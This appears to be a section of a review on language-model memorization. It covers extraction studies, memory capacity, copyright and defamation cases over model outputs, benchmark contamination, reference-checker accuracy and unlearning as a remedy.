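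If each sample has probability p of producing a passage, the chance of producing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.01, 100 samples give only a 63 percent chance. For a 90 percent chance, n must be at least log(0.1)/log(0.99), or about 230 samples. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched.

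Failing to repeat a suspicious output is weak evidence against memorization. Suppose a user gets a false reference once, then asks the same question ten more times and never sees it again. If the model had memorized the reference and had a 1 percent chance of producing it on each attempt, all ten attempts would still miss it about 90 percent of the time.

Exact matching also misses near-verbatim copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowed an edit distance of up to five tokens. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training corpus:

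| What counts as a success | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the most probable token each time gives the passage | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Random sampling gives it with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate was about four times the lowest for the same model and passages. All four rates were near zero for Wikipedia text written after the training cutoff, so the looser tests were not just detecting predictable text.

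### From stray passages to whole books

Early studies mostly found short or often-repeated texts. Barmina and colleagues recount that in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found software licences, code and other duplicated text in GPT-2's unprompted outputs. Gan and colleagues survey later work, which found that larger models memorize more and that removing duplicates from the corpus reduces memorization. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. By 2024 developers routinely published extraction rates for new models.

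Those rates are averages, which hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had trained on. For each book, they tested 100-token passages starting at every tenth character, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token.

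On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3. Yet the passages extracted from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* covered about 96 percent of the book, while for most of the 200 books the figure was below 2 percent. The share of a book covered also depends on the probability required:

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
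|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

All three models had Books3 in their training data, so being in the corpus is not enough for a book to be memorized. Popular books tended to be the most memorized, probably because copies and quotations of them are widespread online. Longer prompts also extracted more text. The passages extracted with 50-token prompts covered about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, compared with nearly 80 percent for 800-token prompts.

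Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of four books from one of the four commercial models they tested. But most of their attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10 percent of the text or less.

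A model can also reproduce parts of a book it never trained on. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, completed a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model most likely learned from other sources.

Some memorized text is practically impossible to extract by sampling. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the same author's newer book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But with a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, sampling could reliably reproduce only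 12.3 percent of the book word for word. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the capacity of small models by training them on random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can only learn to predict it by memorizing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, with 2,048 possibilities for each token, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (model weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

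At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training corpus of one such model at around 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. This comparison is rough, because text compresses well and a model must also store grammar and general knowledge, but it explains why most passages can't be memorized word for word.

Even uncompressed, at 8 bits per character, *The Great Gatsby* would take up the capacity of about 600,000 parameters, less than 0.001% of a 70-billion-parameter model. A model can therefore have a low average extraction rate and still hold several complete novels.

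The capacity estimate depends on what the model stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. This supports Guo and Li's premise that even large models have too little memory for isolated facts.

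Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text without duplicates and found that extraction became rarer as the corpus grew. Eventually, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, which led the researchers to conclude that the remaining successes came from the models' general ability to predict text. Cooper and colleagues object that this comparison did not account for unseen passages with near-duplicates in the training data. They also point out that the failure of one extraction procedure does not show that another would fail. In any case, the result is a poor guide to ordinary corpora, where a popular quotation may appear hundreds of times.

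### Copying in response to ordinary requests

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested models with everyday writing requests rather than by giving them 50 tokens of a book and checking the next 50, which few users do. They gave 3,696 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the answers. They counted every character that was part of an exact match of at least 50 characters.

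By this measure, between 7 and 15 percent of the average answer matched text on the web, depending on the model. These models are now old, but the differences between tasks are still informative. Explanatory writing, such as tutorials, had at least three times as much matching text as creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27 percent. Half of the answers to short-story prompts from Reddit contained no match.

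Fifty characters is only about nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Aerni and colleagues therefore compared the models with people doing the same tasks. For short stories and simple explanations, the median person had no matching text, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5 percent. For film reviews, the human average was over 7 percent, mostly because of plagiarism. Of 135 human reviews that were at least 80 percent copied, 101 repeated older reviews from the same website.

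In another comparison, the researchers asked each model for news articles about real events from before and after its training cutoff. The share of matching text was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Stock journalistic phrases should be equally common in both sets of articles, so much of the difference probably comes from memorization.

Long matches were rare. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. The longest matches included code for setting up a web server and 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Some matches were real quotations that the model attributed to the wrong person or left unattributed.

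Barmina and colleagues made a newer measurement with three open-corpus models, including OLMo 3 32B. They could search the models' actual training data instead of a sample of the web, and they counted outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens, which is much longer than 50 characters:

| What the model received | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
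| Sentences similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The ranges cover different models and corpora. Unprompted outputs had so many matches largely because the models produced licences, code and web templates, which appear many times in the training data. But 6.6 percent of unprompted outputs from the model Comma contained a long match with text that occurred only once in the corpus, so a copied error could in principle come from a single page.

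When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the model continued with that document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents. The standard extraction test would miss these because it checks only for the expected continuation. A false reference or quotation may likewise come from a page on a different subject.

These were base models, and the prompts were not real user requests, so the rates may not hold for chatbots. Evidence from newer chatbots is limited. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had OpenAI models, including GPT-6-sol, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data, but the models did not reproduce them. The longest runs of shared words were entries from standard reference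 lists. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalls heavily cited papers best, and suggests that models are more likely to repeat references word for word than most other academic text.

### Apparent leaks that the model made up

People can also mistake invented text for a leak. A model may produce a convincing telephone number, company memo or page of a novel that matches nothing in its training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced one passage as text from *The Da Vinci Code*. Ahmed and colleagues found phrases from the book in it, but no match long enough to be evidence of memorization. A reader without the book could not reliably tell such a passage from a real extract.

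Extraction researchers compare a model's output with a known text before claiming a leak, and they ignore short matches. Ahmed and colleagues first joined matching runs that were no more than two words apart and discarded any result shorter than 20 words. They then joined the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and kept only those with at least 100 matching words. Nasr and colleagues, who could not see ChatGPT's training data either, required an exact match of 50 tokens with a large collection of web text.

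A match is weak evidence of memorization if the prompt forces it, as with the Gretzky quotation. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 unseen ones, and it repeated both sets equally well. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes a study of book extraction for a subtler version of this problem. The prompts summarized the passages the researchers hoped to extract, so a model could have assembled short matches from the summary. The researchers did not run the same procedure on books the model had never seen, so nobody knows how many of the matches were false positives.

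Unseen text can contain memorized passages. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, one of the control books that Cooper and colleagues used, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. They had to remove such quotations before using the book to set a threshold, because otherwise the threshold would have been too high and they would have missed real memorization.

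Hallucination researchers could adopt most of these rules, but they would need to change the minimum lengths. The invented reference to owls hunting in snow is 17 words long, and 50 tokens is roughly 38 words, so the reference would fail a 50-token minimum even if the model had copied it exactly from a web page. For short items like this, a comparison with control references is a better test than any minimum length.

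Words from the user's request should not count towards a match either. Aerni and colleagues subtracted any text that an answer shared with its prompt. If a user asks for a paper by Halvorsen and Pike on owls in snow, a match on the authors and the subject shows only that the model followed the request. Matches on the journal, the volume and the exact title are better evidence of memorization.

Extraction and hallucination research also treat an unsuccessful search differently. Extraction researchers set strict standards and accept that they will miss some memorized text. If an output fails their test, they make no claim about it. Hallucination researchers often count an item as invented if a search fails to find it. If they used strict extraction rules, more copied items would fail the test and be counted as invented. A third category for outputs of unknown origin would avoid this.

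### Why extraction rates don't give the share of copied errors

Extraction studies start with known texts and count how many the model reproduces. Estimating what share of a model's errors are copied requires starting with its false outputs and searching the training data for them.

A model's extraction rate can be very different from the share of its apparent fabrications that are copied from training text. Suppose a model can reproduce 1 percent of the passages in its corpus and also produces 1,000 references that look false. None of these references is a copy if the model assembled them all from pieces of real papers, but 600 might be copies if it learned most of them from a few widely repeated web pages. The extraction rate is 1 percent either way, because it is calculated without those references.

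An extraction test also usually supplies 50 tokens of the source, while someone who asks for a paper on owls supplies only a subject. In the Hubble experiments, models recalled a person's details much better from the rest of the biography than from the name alone. This difference in prompts would make extraction tests overestimate copying in ordinary answers. But the tests can also underestimate it, because they miss short items and text from unexpected documents.

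Barmina and colleagues came closer to the right design by tracing 200,000 outputs through whole training corpora without deciding in advance which document each should match. However, they did not check whether the outputs were true. A follow-up study could ask factual questions of a chatbot with an open training corpus, check the answers, and trace the true and false ones in the same way. That would show whether false answers have a source in the corpus more or less often than true ones.

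## Copyright, personal data and benchmark scores

Whether a model copied a passage or made it up can decide a lawsuit, because a memorized passage may infringe copyright and a made-up one usually doesn't. The distinction also affects what people can demand when a chatbot spreads falsehoods about them, and how reliably a model's high test score indicates ability.

### When copied text infringes

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts. Whether the model copied the text therefore makes no legal difference for most errors that people mistake for inventions. A reference, a package name or a birthday is either a fact or too short to protect. Lemley and Cooper note that models often memorize the standard copyright notice printed in books, and that doing so would not be infringement.

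Whether a model memorized a text matters for copyright when the text is a longer passage, such as song lyrics, a news article or pages of a novel. Infringement requires copying, so an author who happens to write the same words as somebody else is not liable. The control texts from extraction research could therefore be useful evidence in court, because they show how often a match would occur without memorization.

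A few invented words don't make a copied passage lawful, because US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, not identical. An output can also reuse other elements of a book in new wording. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a different story, but its narrator was still James Stark, known as Sandman Slim. Neither name was in the prompt. US law sometimes protects distinctive characters, so even a passage that matches no sentence of the book could lead to a dispute.

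### Whether the model itself is a copy

If a model's weights count as a copy of a novel it has memorized, the developer and anyone who downloads the model may be liable even if nobody has asked it for the text. Lemley and Cooper point out that this would expose developers who publish their weights to more claims than companies that keep them private, although there is no reason to think open models do authors more harm.

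Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. A computer file qualifies, even though it doesn't look like a book. But unlike a file, a model may produce a memorized novel on one run and something else on the next. Lemley and Cooper found no US precedent that settles whether such a model's weights are a copy.

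They compare the models to more familiar technologies. A compressed photograph has lost some detail, but it is still a partial copy because it produces the same image each time it is opened. Microsoft Word can produce all seven *Harry Potter* novels, but only if somebody types them in, so nobody would say that Word contains them. The two cases differ in how much of the original work the user must supply to get it out.

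With a fixed decoding procedure, Llama 3.1 70B generates the first *Harry Potter* novel from a few opening words every time, so Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. *Sandman Slim* was also in the training data, but they could not extract it, so they think the model does not contain a copy of it in any meaningful legal sense. They conclude that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort.

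A work that comes out about once in 1,000 attempts is harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper argue that the other 999 outputs can't all have been stored in the model, since it can produce more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the model generates those texts on the fly, it seems to generate the memorized one that way too. But they acknowledge that each of the 999 might have had a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorized text 100,000 times as probable as any of them. They tentatively conclude that there is probably no copy in the legal sense when extraction takes thousands of attempts.

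The number of attempts needed to extract a passage is an unreliable basis for a legal test, because it depends on the decoding procedure. A passage with a probability of 0.1 percent may be more probable than any other continuation. Random sampling would need about 1,000 attempts on average to produce it, while a procedure that looks for the most probable sequence could find it every time. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer under such a test may change as extraction methods improve. A developer could release a model that seems lawful and learn years later, through a new research technique, that it contains copies.

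Cooper has moved towards a narrower view of when a model is a copy of a text. *The Files are in the Computer*, which Cooper wrote with James Grimmelmann, treated a model as a copy of whatever it had memorized, and counted a text as memorized whenever the probability of reproducing it was too high for coincidence. Lemley and Cooper keep that standard for memorization but do not think meeting it is enough to make a model a legal copy.

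In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Adi Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a text from a model doesn't necessarily mean that the weights contain a copy. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a recognizable image appears only after another system has interpreted the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second system, since the model generates the text itself. They also note that a valid extraction test rules out the prompt as the source. Their reply is convincing for *Harry Potter*, where a few opening words cannot supply a 304-page book, but weaker for short passages and long prompts.

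Even if a model is a copy, its developer may have a defence. Courts sometimes disregard trivial copying, and Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this to memorized text that users can rarely extract. The copy might also be fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Lemley and Cooper would prefer liability to depend only on what reaches people, but they doubt that it does under current law.

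Lemley discloses having represented the defendants in several of these cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and having no clients as of July 2026. The functional test would benefit such companies by clearing developers of liability for many memorized works. But it would also make Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a copy of *Harry Potter*, so the conclusion does not simply defend a former client.

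### Munich and London

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions a week apart in November 2025. In Munich, the German collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges were convinced that ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorization was itself a reproduction. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

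ChatGPT had altered some of the lyrics, but its outputs still infringed copyright because the original elements remained recognizable, as Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not its users, since simple prompts had been enough to produce them. GEMA also argued that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights, but the court dismissed that claim, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes.

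In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this claim, writing that the model stores none of Getty's works and that its weights are only the result of patterns it learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

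The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that under this reasoning the model may produce images nearly identical to its training images without storing any of them. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling, though part of the difference may lie in the evidence. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* observes that Getty seems not to have shown clearly memorized outputs, while GEMA had lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word. The courts also applied different statutes to different kinds of model. Smith's description of weights as the product of learned patterns may well be accurate for most of Getty's photographs, but it would poorly describe how Llama 3.1 70B holds *Harry Potter*.

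Getty did succeed on a few images that carried its watermarks. CMS, another law firm, describes these findings as narrow and limited to isolated, historic examples of the iStock and Getty Images marks. The watermarks resemble misplaced text, in that a memorized watermark can appear on a new picture. It then falsely suggests that the picture came from Getty. Trade mark law can deal with this even if the picture copies no particular photograph.

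Neither ruling is final. The German appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, the second case concerned the music generator Suno and six songs, including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", and the judgment can still be appealed. In Britain, Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty had received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal is due to hear that appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

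The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, but it may not settle how copyright applies to model weights. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot that drew on its news articles. Mondaq reports that Google attributed any similarity to coincidence or hallucination. A coincidental resemblance involves no copying, so a company accused of copying has a reason to call its output a hallucination.

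In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he also advised that retrieving articles live and reusing them in answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. His opinion does not bind the judges. If a chatbot has a search tool, text that appears fabricated may also have been copied from a page the system had just retrieved, rather than from its weights.

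### Outputs in the American cases

No US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized. In June 2025, two judges in California found that training on books was fair use, but neither ruling depended on copied outputs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Judge William Alsup noted that it would have been a different case if it had. His ruling, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), also treats any copies that training reasonably required "within the LLM or otherwise" as part of a transformative use, one that serves a new purpose.

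Alsup treated Anthropic's collection of pirated books separately and did not excuse it. Anthropic settled the claims over those books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 article in The Rio Times.

According to the evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 tokens in a row from the plaintiffs' books, which included *Sandman Slim*. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. If the publisher of *Harry Potter* had been a plaintiff, the evidence about outputs could have been very different, even with the same or a similar model and training method.

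The lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 illustrates the difference between copying and invention. The complaint included about 100 examples in which GPT-4 continued Times articles nearly word for word. It also included examples of models attributing invented material to the Times. In one, a model supplied the title and date of a nonexistent Times report linking orange juice to a form of cancer. In another, Microsoft's chatbot listed 15 heart-healthy foods that it said a Times article recommended, but the article did not mention 12 of them.

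The Times could not claim copyright in an article it had never written, so it relied on trademark law, arguing that attaching its name to inaccurate text damaged the name's reputation. The same company can therefore face a copyright claim for copying the newspaper's articles and a trademark claim for attributing inaccurate text to it.

OpenAI responded that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to obtain the copied passages. That argument could matter a great deal for whether the model is a copy under a functional test, but it matters less for the outputs, which may infringe however many attempts they took. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claim that outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's articles. The complaint asks the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate Times articles. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still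 pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance, a writers' organization that follows the litigation.

### A false story with true details

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025.

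The correct details look memorized, but they could be guesses. A story about two murdered sons and one survivor requires three sons, and Holmen's home town, Trondheim, is one of Norway's largest cities. Asking the model about other private people with similar names would show how often it gets such details right. noyb searched newspaper archives in case ChatGPT had confused Holmen with somebody else, and found no explanation for the murder story. On this evidence, the accusation is more like an invention than an error copied from a source.

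Defamation law and EU data protection law treat the two parts of the story differently:

| | Correct details | False accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Usually lawful, but they help to show whom the story is about | Can be defamatory if someone else reads it and the publisher was at fault |
| EU data protection | Personal data, which a company needs a legal basis to use | Also personal data, which the person can ask the company to correct or erase |

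The true details can therefore make the false part more harmful, both legally and in practice. An invented murder story about a Norwegian man defames him only if people can tell who he is, and the correct name, town and family identify him.

The source of the accusation also affects who may be liable. If a model copied it from an old web page, the accused person could sue whoever published the page. The model's developer might still be liable, since repeating a libel is generally treated as publishing it. However, US law protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. It is unsettled whether this covers chatbots, but a company would have a better argument if the model had quoted a website than if it had composed the accusation itself.

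US courts have so far offered little help to people whom chatbots misrepresent. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist quickly realized that the story was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed.

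European regulators give such warnings less weight. A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reported in May 2024 that users are likely to take a chatbot's statements about people as accurate. It said that warning users about possible errors does not satisfy the separate legal duty to keep personal data accurate.

EU law also entitles people to know what data a company holds about them and any available information about its source. A developer might be able to name the source document for a memorized statement, but there may be none for an invented one. In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, noyb represented a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it. Statistical theory predicts errors like a wrong birthday even without a false source, so searching the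 training data for a record to correct might have achieved nothing.

Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself holds personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that it does not, and that people's rights therefore apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model's weights. The commissioner also cautioned that a model can produce a correct detail by coincidence. Extraction researchers use control texts to answer the same objection.

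The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract the data directly or obtain it through ordinary queries, even unintentionally. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

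This resembles Lemley and Cooper's functional test, but the threshold is probably lower. Someone who wants a free copy of a novel is unlikely to run a prompt 1,000 times, but a stalker looking for a home address might, and software makes it easy. The same weights could therefore hold personal data under EU law without containing a copy under US copyright law.

### Test answers recalled from training

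A model can memorize a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Contamination occurs when test questions get into the training data, so that a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. The Hubble experiments showed that a single copy of a question can be enough for this to happen.

One way to detect contamination is to give a model part of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics test. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, its rate fell to zero. Mathematics problems often have predictable wording, but this drop rules that out as the main explanation.

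The finding also undermined reports from several groups that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. The rewards had probably helped the models recall memorized answers.

Fresh questions avoid the problem, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place and considers human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The best models still did well on newer and harder competitions, so contamination had inflated their scores but did not account for all of their ability.

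Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *None of the Others* (2025), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", so a model that had only memorized the right option could no longer choose it. Accuracy fell by an average of 57 percent on the public test MMLU and by 50 percent on a set of private exam questions. Models could hardly have memorized the private questions, so most of the fall probably came from the new format being harder rather than from contamination.

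Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key provide a more specific test of memorization. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors. When the key is wrong, a model that works out the answer will disagree with it, while a model that memorized the key will repeat the mistake and be marked correct.

Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 100 questions, and a model gives the key's wrong answer on 60 of them. If similar models trained before the test was published gave only 20 of those wrong answers, the newer model may have memorized the key. If they gave 55, the evidence for memorization is much weaker, because the key's writers may have shared a common misconception that models learn elsewhere. The best questions for detecting memorization have arbitrary mistakes in the key, such as a misprinted letter, that others are unlikely to make independently.

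OpenAI found something similar in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. In February 2026 it explained why it had stopped relying on the test. Its staff examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the staff considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the name from the release notes of a later version of Django, a toolkit for building websites.

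That knowledge need not have come from the benchmark, since a programmer who had read the release notes would also have known the name. But the score was supposed to measure whether the model could solve the problem from the description, and in this case it measured recall. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports that models given only the description of a fault named the file that needed fixing with up to 76 percent accuracy, but with at most 53 percent for projects outside the benchmark. Because the models did this well on outside projects, some of their accuracy on the benchmark must have been educated guessing.

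### When a hallucination test leaks

Contamination can also make a model seem to hallucinate less than it does. Suppose a model gives false answers to 40 percent of questions it hasn't seen, but has memorized the answers to 30 percent of a public test. Its measured hallucination rate on that test will be 0.7 × 40, or 28 percent, although it is no more reliable on other questions. A developer who compares it with an older model might credit the lower rate to better training.

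TruthfulQA is especially vulnerable to memorization because its questions and answers have been public since 2021. A model could learn from the test itself that smashing a mirror brings no bad luck, yet still repeat misconceptions that the test doesn't cover. If the answer key contained an error, a model that recalled the error would appear more truthful than one that answered correctly.

Hallucination tests that ask about things that don't exist can leak in a different way. In HALoGEN's senator task, for example, the correct answer is always no, so a model trained on the published prompts could learn to answer no to any question in that format without learning anything more about senators. A model could also learn to decline questions about a published list of invented animals and still describe a newly invented one in detail.

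Bang and colleagues designed HalluLens to generate new questions for each evaluation, partly to prevent such leaks. This protects the individual questions, but a model can still learn their format. New questions also need reliable answers. If software produces those answers from a single source, real items missing from that source will be scored as hallucinations, so tests with newly generated questions may be more likely to mark correct answers wrong.

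## Choosing a remedy by cause

A remedy that fixes one kind of false output can leave another untouched or make it worse. Suppose a checker wrongly flags real papers, and the developer responds by training the chatbot to decline more questions. The chatbot will then withhold good references, and the checker will be as faulty as before. The five explanations also call for action by different people:

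| Explanation | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A better check | Whoever runs the checker |
| Copied error | Corrected or filtered training data, or unlearning | The developer |
| Misplaced text | Training on when not to produce the text | The developer |
| Recombination | Looking up the record and checking each detail | The user or the developer |
| Sourceless invention | Abstention | Mainly the developer |

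### Checkers that flag fewer real papers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on a mix of real and false references. Individual checkers wrongly flagged between 4 and 70 percent of the real ones. An audit also found 27 real papers labeled as false in the test's original answer key.

Suppose the papers submitted to a conference contain 2,000 references, of which 40 are false. At the rates that Kim and colleagues measured, some of the checkers would perform as follows:

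| Checker | False references caught (of 40) | Real references flagged (of 1,960) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 316 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 39 | 937 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | 1,376 |
| Two-stage checker | 40 | 73 |

GPT-5.1 did so badly on real references because it tended to flag one when a single database had no record of it, although each covers only part of the literature. The two-stage checker avoids this by first using a program with fixed rules to compare each reference with several databases and sort it as verified, false or uncertain. A language model then searches further for the uncertain ones only. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

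They recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and leaving other doubtful cases to a person. Recent papers need particular care, since GPT-5.1 without lookups wrongly flagged 41 percent of real papers in the main test and 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five available tools and found similar weaknesses, including incomplete databases and errors reading references from documents.

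### Removing copied errors

A developer can correct or delete a false statement before training. After training, the main option is unlearning, which is further training that makes chosen text less probable. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) tested two unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Before unlearning, the model continued 15.6 percent of a set of book passages closely enough to count as copying. After it unlearned those books, the rate was 0.4 percent with one method and zero with the other. Copying from web pages fell much less, from 33.4 to about 28 percent.

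This narrow effect is a drawback for a developer who wants to stop all copying, but it suits removing one false reference. Unlearning did some collateral damage, as the share of well-known books and poems that the model could quote when given their titles fell from 26.5 to 17 percent. Because Chen and colleagues unlearned genuine passages rather than errors, their results don't show whether a model that forgets a false reference will give a correct one or make up another.

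Both approaches require finding every version of the error. *Merlin* (2026) cites an estimate that near-duplicates contribute about 80 percent as much to memorization as exact copies, so deleting only the exact copies of a false reference could leave much of the problem. Filtering web text also misses falsehoods in a model's own reasoning. Training can reinforce those falsehoods when it rewards only the final answer.

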